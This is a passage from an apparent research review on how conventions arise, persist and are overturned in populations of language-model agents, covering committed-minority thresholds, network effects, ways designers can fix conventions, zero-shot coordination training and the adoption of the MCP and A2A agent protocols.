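*The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, gives the same figure of about 10%. It also notes that some models have no threshold. In the Moran process, where agents copy each convention in proportion to how common it is around them, even an uncommitted minority always has some chance of taking over. In other variants of the naming game, the threshold can be as high as 40%.

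The main evidence on people comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, confederates (people working with the experimenters) tried to replace the norm. Any member of a group could meet any other, and the experimenters varied the share of confederates from group to group.

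Minorities consistently overturned the norm once they reached a critical mass of about 25%. Bin Tareaf uses this result as the human benchmark in SILICA and places the change between 21% and 25%. That range comes from a single experiment with few groups, so it is less precise than it looks. In the magnet model, conformity of about βJ = 3 gives a threshold of about 25% without any bias.

### Two thresholds for each model

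Flint Ashery and colleagues also ran the two-letter game with a convention already in place. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, added committed agents who always named the other, and counted how many it took to convert the group. They considered a group of N agents converted when at least 95% of its last 3N meetings had ended in a match. For most models, the committed agents had 30 population rounds to convert the group.

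Here M is the strong convention, the one that groups reached more often from a blank start, and Q is the weak one.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

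For three of the four models, the strong convention takes more agents to overturn than the weak one. Claude's two thresholds are equal, which fits the earlier finding that M's lead in Claude's 40 runs could have been due to chance. Both thresholds are also close to the human figure.

How often a letter wins from a blank start is otherwise a poor guide to how much of the group it takes to overturn it. M won all 40 runs with both Llama 3 models, yet overturning it took 12.5% of the group in one and 42% in the other. With Llama-2, Q won only four of 40 runs, but once every agent was using Q, overturning it took nearly half the group. Llama-2 agents seem to hold firmly to whichever letter they are using, and also to have a bias between letters.

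Even that description doesn't quite fit the magnet model, in which the two thresholds for a pair of options can never add up to more than 100%. Without noise, the thresholds are 50% plus and minus the same amount, and noise only lowers them. Llama-2's thresholds add up to 113%. The deadline could explain the excess, since a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The agents' memory could also explain it, if agents give weight to their own past choices as well as their partners'.

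Comparisons between the rows also need care. The Llama-3 groups were twice as large as those of the other models, their agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and each experiment was run only three times instead of ten. The Llama-3 threshold of 2% is one agent in 48, the smallest minority the experiment could test.

### Twelve smaller models

Bin Tareaf ran a similar test in the SILICA naming game, using committed minorities of 10% to 40%. The threshold was the smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

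| Threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| Not overturned at any tested share | Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B |

Two of the other three models formed no convention that a minority could overturn, and R1-Distill was not included in this test. Resistance to overturning did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since Qwen3-14B's convention was harder to overturn than those of both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 models.

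Bin Tareaf observes that none of the seven measured thresholds falls in the human range of 21% to 25%. This is partly because of the gaps between the tested shares: a model listed at 30% might tip at a somewhat lower, untested share.

There is also reason to expect high thresholds here, because the shuffled lists showed that the fastest groups settled on a name the agents already favoured. A minority promoting another name then has to overturn a strong convention, so the test gives little evidence of how easily the same models would give up a weak one.

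One run shows how the change proceeds. Six committed agents in a group of 24 Qwen3-32B agents took 162 meetings to convert the rest, or about 13 games per agent. The committed agents never switched, so each of their failed meetings gave an ordinary agent a reason to. (Bin Tareaf chose this run because the minority won, so it illustrates the process and does not count as further evidence.)

### Hard to reverse compared with what?

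A threshold also depends on the option that the minority promotes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured it for every pair among eight emotion words, in both directions, with four models. They extended the earlier equation for the shares of agents in each memory state. If x_k is the share of agents who are not committed and have memory k, the population is steady when

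x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j) + p Σ_i x_i Q_k(i).

The first sum covers meetings between ordinary agents, as before. The second covers meetings with committed agents, where Q_k(i) is the probability that an agent with memory i moves to memory k after such a meeting. The ordinary agents' shares add up to 1 − p. Simulations of finite populations gave the same thresholds as the equation.

In populations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. A third word could replace the second with only 21% committed, and switching back from the third to the second took 29%.

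In more extreme pairs, populations abandoned one word for its rival without any committed agents, and no committed share, however large, could bring them back. For some pairs in Llama-3.2-3B populations, even the smallest committed minority overturned the old word, but the new one never became a lasting convention.

How hard a convention is to reverse therefore depends on the convention, the alternative it faces, and the kind of agents involved, so it isn't a general property of agent populations, or even of a particular model. A designer who finds that a group resists one rival word has learned very little about how it would respond to another.

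Flint and colleagues found that the critical mass can rise or fall as a population grows, before settling at a fixed value. Thresholds from groups of 24 may differ from that value, so they can't be assumed to hold for a deployment with thousands of agents.

### Leaving without a push

The table shows zero for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct because its groups moved from Q to M on their own, as mentioned earlier. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on each letter and added no other agents. Groups of the other three models kept their starting letter. Llama-3.1 groups that started on M also kept it, apart from small fluctuations, but those that started on Q switched to M immediately.

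A convention that ends through random errors normally lasts for a long and unpredictable time, as in the earlier calculations of waiting times. The immediate move away from Q therefore suggests that there was no barrier to cross, even though every agent had just seen five successful rounds on Q.

However, a convention that looks stable when left undisturbed is not necessarily robust. Flint Ashery and colleagues compared groups of the two Llama 3 models that had agreed on M. Left alone, the Llama-3.1 agents occasionally tried Q, while the Llama-3 agents did not. But adding one agent committed to Q disturbed the Llama-3 groups more. For a short time, some of their agents' memories contained only successful rounds on Q.

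In larger populations, whether a convention survives on its own can depend on which agents meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Llama populations that had agreed on "short" abandoned it not only when fully mixed, as described earlier, but also on every other network. But they abandoned "her" for "his" on every network except the fully mixed one.

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) reports a different kind of instability. Groups of ten agents chose among ten invented labels for 200 rounds. When agents remembered earlier rounds and the pairing rules kept different agents in contact, Qwen2.5-14B groups reached full agreement in all 72 runs but later lost it in every run. Only 31 runs ended in agreement, and none held it throughout the last 20 rounds. Qwen2.5-32B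 groups also reached full agreement in all 72 runs, but they lost it in only three and finished with a stable convention every time.

The order of rounds in an agent's memory explains some of this. Saab and Abdallah gave single agents histories in which one label appeared four times and another once. When the label that appeared once was the most recent, the 14B model preferred it in 69% of tests and the 32B model in 3%. An agent that gives so much weight to the latest round can turn one stray answer into several by repeating it.

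To test sensitivity to order in groups, they inserted a conflicting record into the memories of agents who had already agreed. When the record was the newest in memory, it broke the agreement in all 18 runs with each model. When it was the oldest, it did so in ten of 18 runs with the 14B model and in none with the 32B model. Every group recovered afterwards, so sensitivity to order can't be the whole reason 14B groups kept losing their conventions.

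### Groups that split

Some populations never have a single convention to overturn. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight fixed networks, where each agent had three neighbours. Four of the networks had short paths between all the agents, and the other four had tighter clusters with longer paths between them. By the end, agents in the clustered networks matched their partners 89% to 94% of the time, although the whole group was still using several letters. Each cluster had its own convention, and most meetings took place inside clusters.

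With a longer memory, more conventions survived on both kinds of network, but groups settled faster on one kind and more slowly on the other. The table shows how many rounds a group took to reach its final number of conventions, where one round is a meeting of two agents.

| Memory | Well-connected networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 419 | 926 |
| 10 rounds | 615 | 190 |

A clustered group with a long memory quickly settles into a lasting division because neighbours keep confirming the local letter. On the well-connected networks, a long memory delays agreement.

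The agents that link different clusters did worst, and a longer memory increased their disadvantage. They meet partners with different conventions, so no single letter works with all of them. Agents whose neighbours are also linked to one another matched more often.

Agents do worse with no memory at all. Saab and Abdallah did 45 runs across five models in which agents had no record of their partners' labels, and none ended in agreement, even though any two agents could meet.

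Another pairing rule matched agents with similar preferences. In one version, all ten agents had a partner in every round, and the program chose the pairs that minimized the total difference in preferences. The groups mixed four models, and none of the 27 runs reached full agreement. Under a related rule that paired agents only if they were similar enough, groups consisting only of Qwen2.5-32B also never agreed in 126 runs with memory, although the same model agreed reliably when the program did not separate the camps.

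A rule like that can also leave some agents without partners. To separate this effect from that of keeping similar agents together in the mixed groups, Saab and Abdallah kept the same participants in each round but paired them at random. The number of runs that ended in agreement rose from 21 of 189 to 31. When they spread the same number of meetings over all the agents, it rose to 78. Both effects had therefore prevented agreement in some runs.

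Contact between agents does not always lead to agreement either. In one set of runs with ten agents, two used the model Yi-1.5-6B and the other eight used Qwen2.5 or TinyLlama models. The two Yi agents repeatedly ended on one label and the other eight on another. When a Yi agent met an agent from another family with a different label, it adopted that label only 1.5% to 3% of the time. Yet groups of only Yi agents nearly always agreed.

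The two Yi agents behaved much like a committed minority of 20%, though no one had instructed them to. They failed to convert the others, who adopted Yi's label in at most 5.7% of such meetings. A designer who mixes model families may therefore create committed agents by accident. Whether those agents overturn the group's convention or only divide the group depends on the other models in it.

### Why position matters

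On a network, which agents are committed can matter more than how many are, though it makes no difference in a fully mixed population. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* measured critical masses in populations of 10,000 agents, using the same lookup tables and word pairs as before. It tested each pair in both directions and counted a share of committed agents as critical if it converted the population in at least half of 200 runs.

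On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, while a few had up to 100. The study placed the committed agents among the best-connected agents (the hubs), among the least connected, or at random.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass |
|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% |
| Random | 16.0% |
| Least connected | 34.9% |

The same order held for every model, word pair and direction, apart from ties where a handful of agents was enough anywhere.

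Most of the difference comes from how often the committed agents take part in meetings. If the simulation picks connections at random, an agent with twice as many neighbours takes part in twice as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 neighbours each, while the average agent has 8.6. When all of them are committed, an ordinary agent's partner is therefore committed with probability 0.025 × 55/8.6, or about 16%. The least connected 34.9% have just over four neighbours each, so they make up about 17% of partners. When committed agents are placed at random, 16% of the population makes up the same share of partners.

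The three medians correspond to nearly the same threshold. The share of meetings that involve a committed agent has to reach a critical level, and the share of agents is only a proxy for it. On a second network, where most agents had four or five neighbours, position mattered less, as this account predicts. The medians there were 6.4% for hubs, 12.8% for random placement and 15.4% for the least connected. Individual cases varied widely. In seven cases across the two networks, all with the committed agents placed among the least connected, the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

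How often individuals communicate can have the same effect as how many connections they have. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) modelled populations in which some individuals communicate more than others. Changing the consensus took about a tenth as many committed individuals when they were very active as when they were chosen at random. The consensus was harder for them to change when the population was divided into communities, much as clusters preserved rival letters among the Gemini agents.

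The network also changes the threshold when the committed agents are placed at random. The table gives medians over the word pairs for a fully mixed population and for one in which every agent has four fixed neighbours.

| Model | Convention under attack | Fully mixed | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 12.8% |
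| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's weak conventions, committed agents can overturn a convention much more easily on the sparse network. One likely reason is that chance puts some agents next to several committed ones, whereas in a fully mixed population every agent is exposed to the same share. If 10% of agents are committed, about 5% of the others have at least two committed agents among their four neighbours. With at least half of their neighbours committed, those agents switch early and then help to convert their other neighbours.

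Llama's strong conventions, by contrast, are harder to overturn on the sparse network than in a fully mixed population. A test in a fully mixed population can therefore overstate or understate a convention's robustness, depending on the model.

Shymanski and colleagues simulated simple agents that follow the local majority, and varied movement, memory and time. Committed agents that stayed in one place had to make up about 25% of the population to bring half of it over to their option. When they moved even slightly, this critical mass fell by about a factor of ten. It rose with longer memory, though each additional remembered step added less than the one before, and fell with longer runs. When committed agents moved often, the critical mass was about the same in a run of 200 steps without memory as in a run of 5,000 steps with a memory of ten steps. A critical mass measured in a short test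 is therefore an upper estimate, because the same minority may succeed later if it stays in the population.

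## When a designer should choose the convention, and how

Choosing a convention before the agents start is usually easier than overturning one later. But it isn't always worth the effort, and some ways of choosing depend more on chance or bias than they seem to.

### When the choice matters

Suppose one of two conventions would be worse than the other. Let p be the chance that the population settles on the worse one if left alone, D the loss from living with it, R the cost of replacing it later, and C the cost of choosing now. After a bad outcome, the designer can either live with it or replace it, so choosing now pays off when

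p × min(D, R) > C.

D is zero in the letter game and in any closed population whose convention affects nobody else, such as a team of agents that needs a shared name for a temporary file. Any name will do, so the designer can let the agents find one. Choosing for them would prevent only a few early mismatches.

D is no longer zero if the options are equal for the agents but not for the people they affect. Delivery agents might gain equally from all arriving at 5 a.m. or all arriving at 11 a.m., while people who live above the shops would much prefer 11. The agents' payoffs would still form a symmetric coordination game, because they don't include the residents' preferences.

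D can also be large when separately formed populations have to work together later. Two populations that each pick one of two options at random will choose different options half the time, and five will all agree only one time in 16. A predictable bias doesn't remove this risk, since large GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations choosing between "her" and "his" would settle on different words every time.

A measured bias towards the worse option raises p, and a large population raises it further. Groups can reverse their members' first preferences, so testing first choices alone isn't enough.

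A bias towards the better option does little to protect a small group. In the earlier magnet example, 24 agents with a slight bias towards the better option would still settle on the worse one about 47% of the time.

R depends on who else relies on the convention. An operator who can rewrite every agent's instructions in an afternoon has little reason to hurry, even if D is large. If the convention has spread into stored records, other companies' software or people's habits, R is much higher.

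When nobody knows yet which option is better, choosing early locks in a guess. The designer may do better to keep R low, for instance by putting a version number in every message so that old and new conventions can run side by side.

### What waiting costs

The magnet model gives a rough price for delay. Take βJ = 1.5 and agents with no lean of their own, and let the designer add a lean of h, perhaps with a sentence in their instructions. For a 95% chance of the wanted outcome from a blank start, the earlier formula for the first winner requires

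h/J = (1.645/1.5) × √(0.75/N) ≈ 0.95/√N,

where 1.645 is the point below which 95% of a normal distribution lies. The lean is about 0.03J for 1,000 agents and 0.01J for 10,000. Once the population has settled on the other option, the designer needs about 0.14J to remove that state, whatever the population's size.

A designer could instead seed a convention by fixing some agents' first choices and then letting those agents behave like any others. Chance imbalances have a standard deviation of about √(3/N), so the seeded share of the population has to be about 1.645 times that. After lock-in, the comparable method is to plant committed agents, who must make up 9% of the population in this example.

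| Number of agents | Lean needed at the start | Lean needed after lock-in | Agents to seed at the start | Committed agents needed after lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03J | 0.14J | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01J | 0.14J | 280 | 900 |
| 100,000 | 0.003J | 0.14J | 900 | 9,000 |

With 1,000 agents, the number of seeded agents is the same as the number of committed agents, but a seeded agent has to cooperate only once, while a committed agent has to keep using the new option until the others have switched.

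A small lean is enough only early on. If the designer adds the lean after each agent has chosen t times on average, its effect on the outcome is multiplied by e^(−0.5t), because the group's own imbalance has been growing. The lean needed therefore doubles about every 1.4 choices per agent. It reaches 0.14J after about three choices each in a population of 1,000, and after about five in a population of 10,000. At that point a typical population is still split only about 60 to 40, so a small lean stops being enough before the convention looks settled.

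If the agents already lean toward the wrong convention, the designer's push also has to cancel that lean. When the lean is 0.02J, 1,000 agents need a push of 0.05J at the start or 0.16J after lock-in.

Timing matters much less in small groups. The early and late pushes are about equal at 50 agents, although the formula is only a rough guide at that size.

These are minimums, and they come from illustrative values of J and h. When a push takes only one sentence in a prompt, a designer can tell every agent which option to use. The minimums matter more when each push costs money or uses up goodwill, as when one company has to persuade others to adopt its format.

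### Ways to fix a convention

To set a stated default, the designer names the option to use in every agent's instructions. Coding agents already work this way. OpenAI's AGENTS.md, released in August 2025, is a standard text file for instructions that any coding agent can follow when working on a software project. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the industry body that now maintains the format, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks have adopted it.

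A default fails if some agents never receive it or if two operators state different defaults. A bias the agents already have toward another convention can also weaken it, so the designer should test the default on a group of agents before relying on it.

Companies that build agents separately can't list every convention those agents will need. Hayler and colleagues therefore tried giving agents a shared text on how to choose, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-written version, an agent should reject any action that relies on a signal whose meaning is arbitrary or on roles the players could swap.

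With this text, agents in the Cat & Dog game consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. Coordination failed less often in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. The text did much less for programs that models had written in advance. An automated search later found a wording about two-thirds shorter that helped Grok more.

An ordinary default would do better in Cat & Dog, because players who both know that "on" means cat earn 10 points. The general rule can also stop agents from forming a convention they need. In a ten-round version of the game, players who guess the signal's meaning once and then stick with the meaning the result establishes would average about 90 points. Agents with the hand-written text kept choosing the safe option, which is worth 50 points over the ten rounds.

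Some tasks require agents to act differently from one another. In another of these games, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap places, but part of the tunnel has room for only one. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither gets through. Hayler and colleagues point to a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other pass.

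Identical agents are at a disadvantage here because, as Dana Angluin proved in 1980, identical deterministic processes cannot always elect a leader. Suppose the processes form a ring, run the same program from the same starting state, and act in step. At each step, they all receive the same messages from their neighbours and move to the same next state, so none can ever become the only leader.

Randomness avoids this problem. If each agent at the tunnel tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go or wait, they choose differently half the time and need two attempts on average. A language model that nearly always gives the same answer is close to Angluin's case. If each agent waits with probability 0.99, their choices differ in only 2% of attempts, so they need about 50 on average.

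If agents have unique identifiers, a rule such as "the lower number goes first" solves the problem at once. A whole group can also pick a convention by treating its lowest-numbered agent as the leader and adopting that agent's option. This only works if everyone sees the same numbers and nobody can copy or fake one. A leader that stops responding can hold up everyone else, and if the leader is biased towards one option, the group will quickly agree on a convention that reflects that bias.

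A shared random draw is neutral as well as quick. Every agent reads the same random number and uses Q if it is even and M if it is odd. The agents must share one number because 1,000 private coin tosses would leave them without a convention, as they were at the start. The number should also come from outside the models, because the recent models Wang tested could not pick fairly between two equal options. Someone still has to decide which option an even number selects, and anyone who controls the draw can repeat it until they like the result.

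In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a stricter approach called social laws. A designer removes some of the agents' actions in advance so that they can't get in one another's way, as traffic rules do for robots moving around a grid. In the letter game, a designer using a social law would have the program reject every M, whereas one using a default would only ask agents to say Q.

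A social law is useful only if every agent can still reach its goals under it. In 1992, Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large case. A law also binds only the agents whose actions the designer controls.

Seeding the early rounds takes less control, but it works only if the agents keep the convention once they reach it. No amount of early seeding would have kept the Llama 3.1 groups on Q, for example, because they left it even when every agent was using it.

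Random relabelling balances outcomes across runs without removing the agents' bias. Before each run, the designer tosses a coin to decide which label stands for which option. Suppose the agents always settle on the label M. Over many runs, each option is called M about half the time, so each wins about half the runs. Within any one run, the bias still determines the outcome, so anyone who knows the result of the toss can predict the winner.

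This can be fair enough for a company that runs hundreds of separate groups and wants neither option to dominate overall. It doesn't help a company that has a single population and needs to avoid one option. It also doesn't work when the label itself matters, as "her" and "his" would in text that people read.

### Training agents to meet strangers

An agent may also have to work with partners whose instructions its designer can't write. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. These agents often practise with copies of themselves, which is called self-play, and pick up conventions that no outsider shares.

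*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but which one varies between training runs, so two agents from different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, which they can identify without having trained together.

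Other-Play trains agents to find that lever. In each practice game, the program gives each player its own random relabelling of the parts of the game that are interchangeable. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, training looks for the strategies with the highest average score

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J here stands for the score and not for conformity. An agent that relies on "the third lever" gains nothing from it, because the third lever is a different one for its partner.

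If all ten levers were worth 1 point, an agent trained this way would have no way to single one out and could match a stranger's choice only one time in ten. Other-Play therefore helps agents avoid an arbitrary convention when they can coordinate some other way, but it can't provide a convention when they need one, as in the letter game.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They let agents relabel the card colours. Agents trained with an existing method scored about 24 when playing with themselves but only 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3, and adding another training task raised it to 22.1.

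Twenty members of a board game club also played with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and tied on two.

Shuffling colours doesn't remove every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the program relabels the colours.

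Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a more basic problem. Other-Play can have several best strategies that don't work with one another, and it gives no way to choose among them. They suggest this might explain why Other-Play agents still score more than 8 points lower with strangers than with themselves. A shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem mathematically, but the research had set out to avoid agreeing on an arbitrary rule in advance. So a designer may still have to choose a convention.

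Symmetry-breaking augmentation also uses relabelling, but to prepare an agent to meet many arbitrary conventions rather than to teach it to avoid them. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) take existing partners, each with its own habits, and relabel the game so that the learning agent sees those habits in many equivalent forms. An agent that has practised with drivers who keep right would also practise with drivers who keep left.

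The simplest test used ten levers and two rounds, and each partner always pulled the same lever. The agent practised with five partners and then met ten, one for each lever. An ordinary agent scored 0.6 on average, because after the first round it could adapt only to the five levers it had practised with. The augmented agent scored 1.1, because it had a one-in-ten chance of matching in the first round and always matched in the second.

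In Hanabi, augmentation raised the score of agents that had practised with six partners from 13.1 to 15.4 when they played with unfamiliar partners of the same kind. Other gains were smaller, and in one case augmentation made agents do worse. They had learned to give fewer colour hints, since a stranger might misread them, and were then paired with partners who relied on those hints. Augmentation suits an agent that joins a population whose convention someone else has already set, but it doesn't help the population pick one.

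Both methods need a list of the game's symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) train a program to find relabellings that preserve the best strategies' scores. They report that agents that had not trained together coordinate better with these relabellings than with the game's own symmetries. Their broader definition covers games that aren't strictly symmetric because two conventions earn the same total but one earns its points later.

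Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, do without a list. They reward agents during training for keeping their choices random. Above some finite strength of this reward, they prove, training ends at the same strategy from any starting point, and that strategy treats interchangeable options alike. (The proof assumes exact training steps. They withdrew an earlier version that also covered ordinary, noisy training, although they still expect it to hold.)

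This is closely related to heating a magnet. Suppose two players gain a point by choosing the same one of two actions. If α is the strength of the reward for randomness and x the probability of the first action, Muglich and colleagues give the condition

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2x − 1)/α)).

With m = 2x − 1, this becomes m = tanh(m/(2α)), the magnet's equation with no field and βJ = 1/(2α). Two opposite conventions exist when α is below one half. Above one half, the only solution is an even split, so training can't break the symmetry.

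Forkel and colleagues reward agents for randomness during training, then have each agent take its most likely action afterward. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a weak randomness reward scored 24.51 with themselves and 15.45 with agents they had not trained with. With a reward five times as strong, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45.

The method fails if the safe option needs a reliable partner. In a version of Cat & Dog where showing the animal deducts 8 points, strangers can count on at most 2 points. At the level of randomness needed to prevent private codes, Alice can't trust Bob to name the animal even when he sees it, so she learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents trained separately became compatible only when the randomness was so strong that they couldn't learn to play well.

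These results come from agents trained on particular games. Hayler and colleagues did not combine such methods with language model training, which they leave to future work, so it is not yet known whether the methods would remove a language model's preference for a particular letter.

### How two agent protocols became standards

Agents already in use depend on shared standards that companies chose for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an AI application connects to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) specifies how agents from different makers find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks.

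Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP, and the company published it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that MCP was created because every new data source needed its own connector. Connecting six applications to 10,000 tools this way would take 60,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once.

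The payments company Block and the software firm Apollo were early adopters of MCP. OpenAI announced on 26 March 2025 that it had added MCP to its toolkit for building agents (reproduced in Willison, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called this notable because the protocol came from a rival. By December 2025, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot also supported it, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or data source available.

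That month, Anthropic handed MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for a say in the foundation's direction, budget and choice of new projects, according to The Stack.

A2A started as an internal Google project, Techzine reports, and had more than 50 partners when Google launched it in April 2025. In June, Google donated it to the Linux Foundation, in a project formed with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). The Linux Foundation (2025) then counted more than 100 supporting companies, and its count passed 150 by April 2026. In August 2026, A2A also moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which by then had over 250 members (Axios, 2026, *Google-backed agentic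 A2A protocol gets a new home*).

People at a few companies therefore wrote both protocols, and people at other companies decided to adopt them, with no involvement from the agents. Adoption may still have involved the kind of lock-in Arthur described, because each new MCP server makes the protocol more useful to the next application. But this happened only once, and the announcements don't compare either protocol with its rivals, so we can't tell from them whether another design could have won. The adoption figures also come mostly from organisations that promote the protocols, and a company that supports a standard may not use it much.

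Google gave up sole control of A2A about two months after launch, while rivals had little invested in alternatives. Later changes made the standard easier to revise. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes a way for agents to negotiate which version to use and for early adopters to move to version 1.0. Version 1.0 also lets agents prove their identity with signed digital cards, which could support the kind of priority order described above.

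The protocols leave many conventions open. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A "the syntactic layer" in the same announcement and expects richer shared meanings to come later. Two agents could exchange valid A2A messages and still disagree about whether "on" means cat or dog, so conventions about content can form without anyone choosing them.

### Looking for conventions on Moltbook

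Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seems a likely place for this to happen. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that within weeks the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents in thousands of communities. The paper also mentions disputes over how to verify the agents and how much people were involved.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they came to follow norms specific to their communities and enforced them across community boundaries. Differences between communities count against the idea that one model's habits explain everything, because its agents should then behave alike in every community.

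But communities may differ for other reasons. Agents with similar instructions from their operators may join the same communities, and a philosophy forum may reward a different style from a finance forum because the subjects differ. A norm also isn't a convention in the sense used here if it has no equally good alternative. Agents that discourage insults, for example, may be following their training.

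The other Moltbook studies that *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises leave the same problem unsolved. Lin and colleagues found that over 150,000 agents had sorted themselves into communities by theme without human guidance. Manik and Wang found that about 18% of 39,026 posts contained language urging others to act, yet toxic replies were rare. They took this as a sign of self-regulation, but models trained to be polite would produce few toxic replies even if no agent had influenced another.

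Riegler and Gautam found coordinated networks of bots on the site. One operator with many accounts could make a habit look popular when it came from a single set of instructions, much as committed agents can impose an option on a group.

None of these findings shows that a convention arose independently of a shared model or shared instructions. Stronger evidence would come from communities that discuss the same subject and could adopt either of two equally good practices, such as two spellings of the same tag. Researchers would need to know each agent's model and instructions, and what it wrote before it joined. If otherwise similar communities settled on different spellings, and newcomers switched to the local one after seeing it, neither a shared model nor shared instructions could easily explain the result. Researchers could also assign new agents to those communities at random, to rule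 out the possibility that agents had chosen communities that already suited them.
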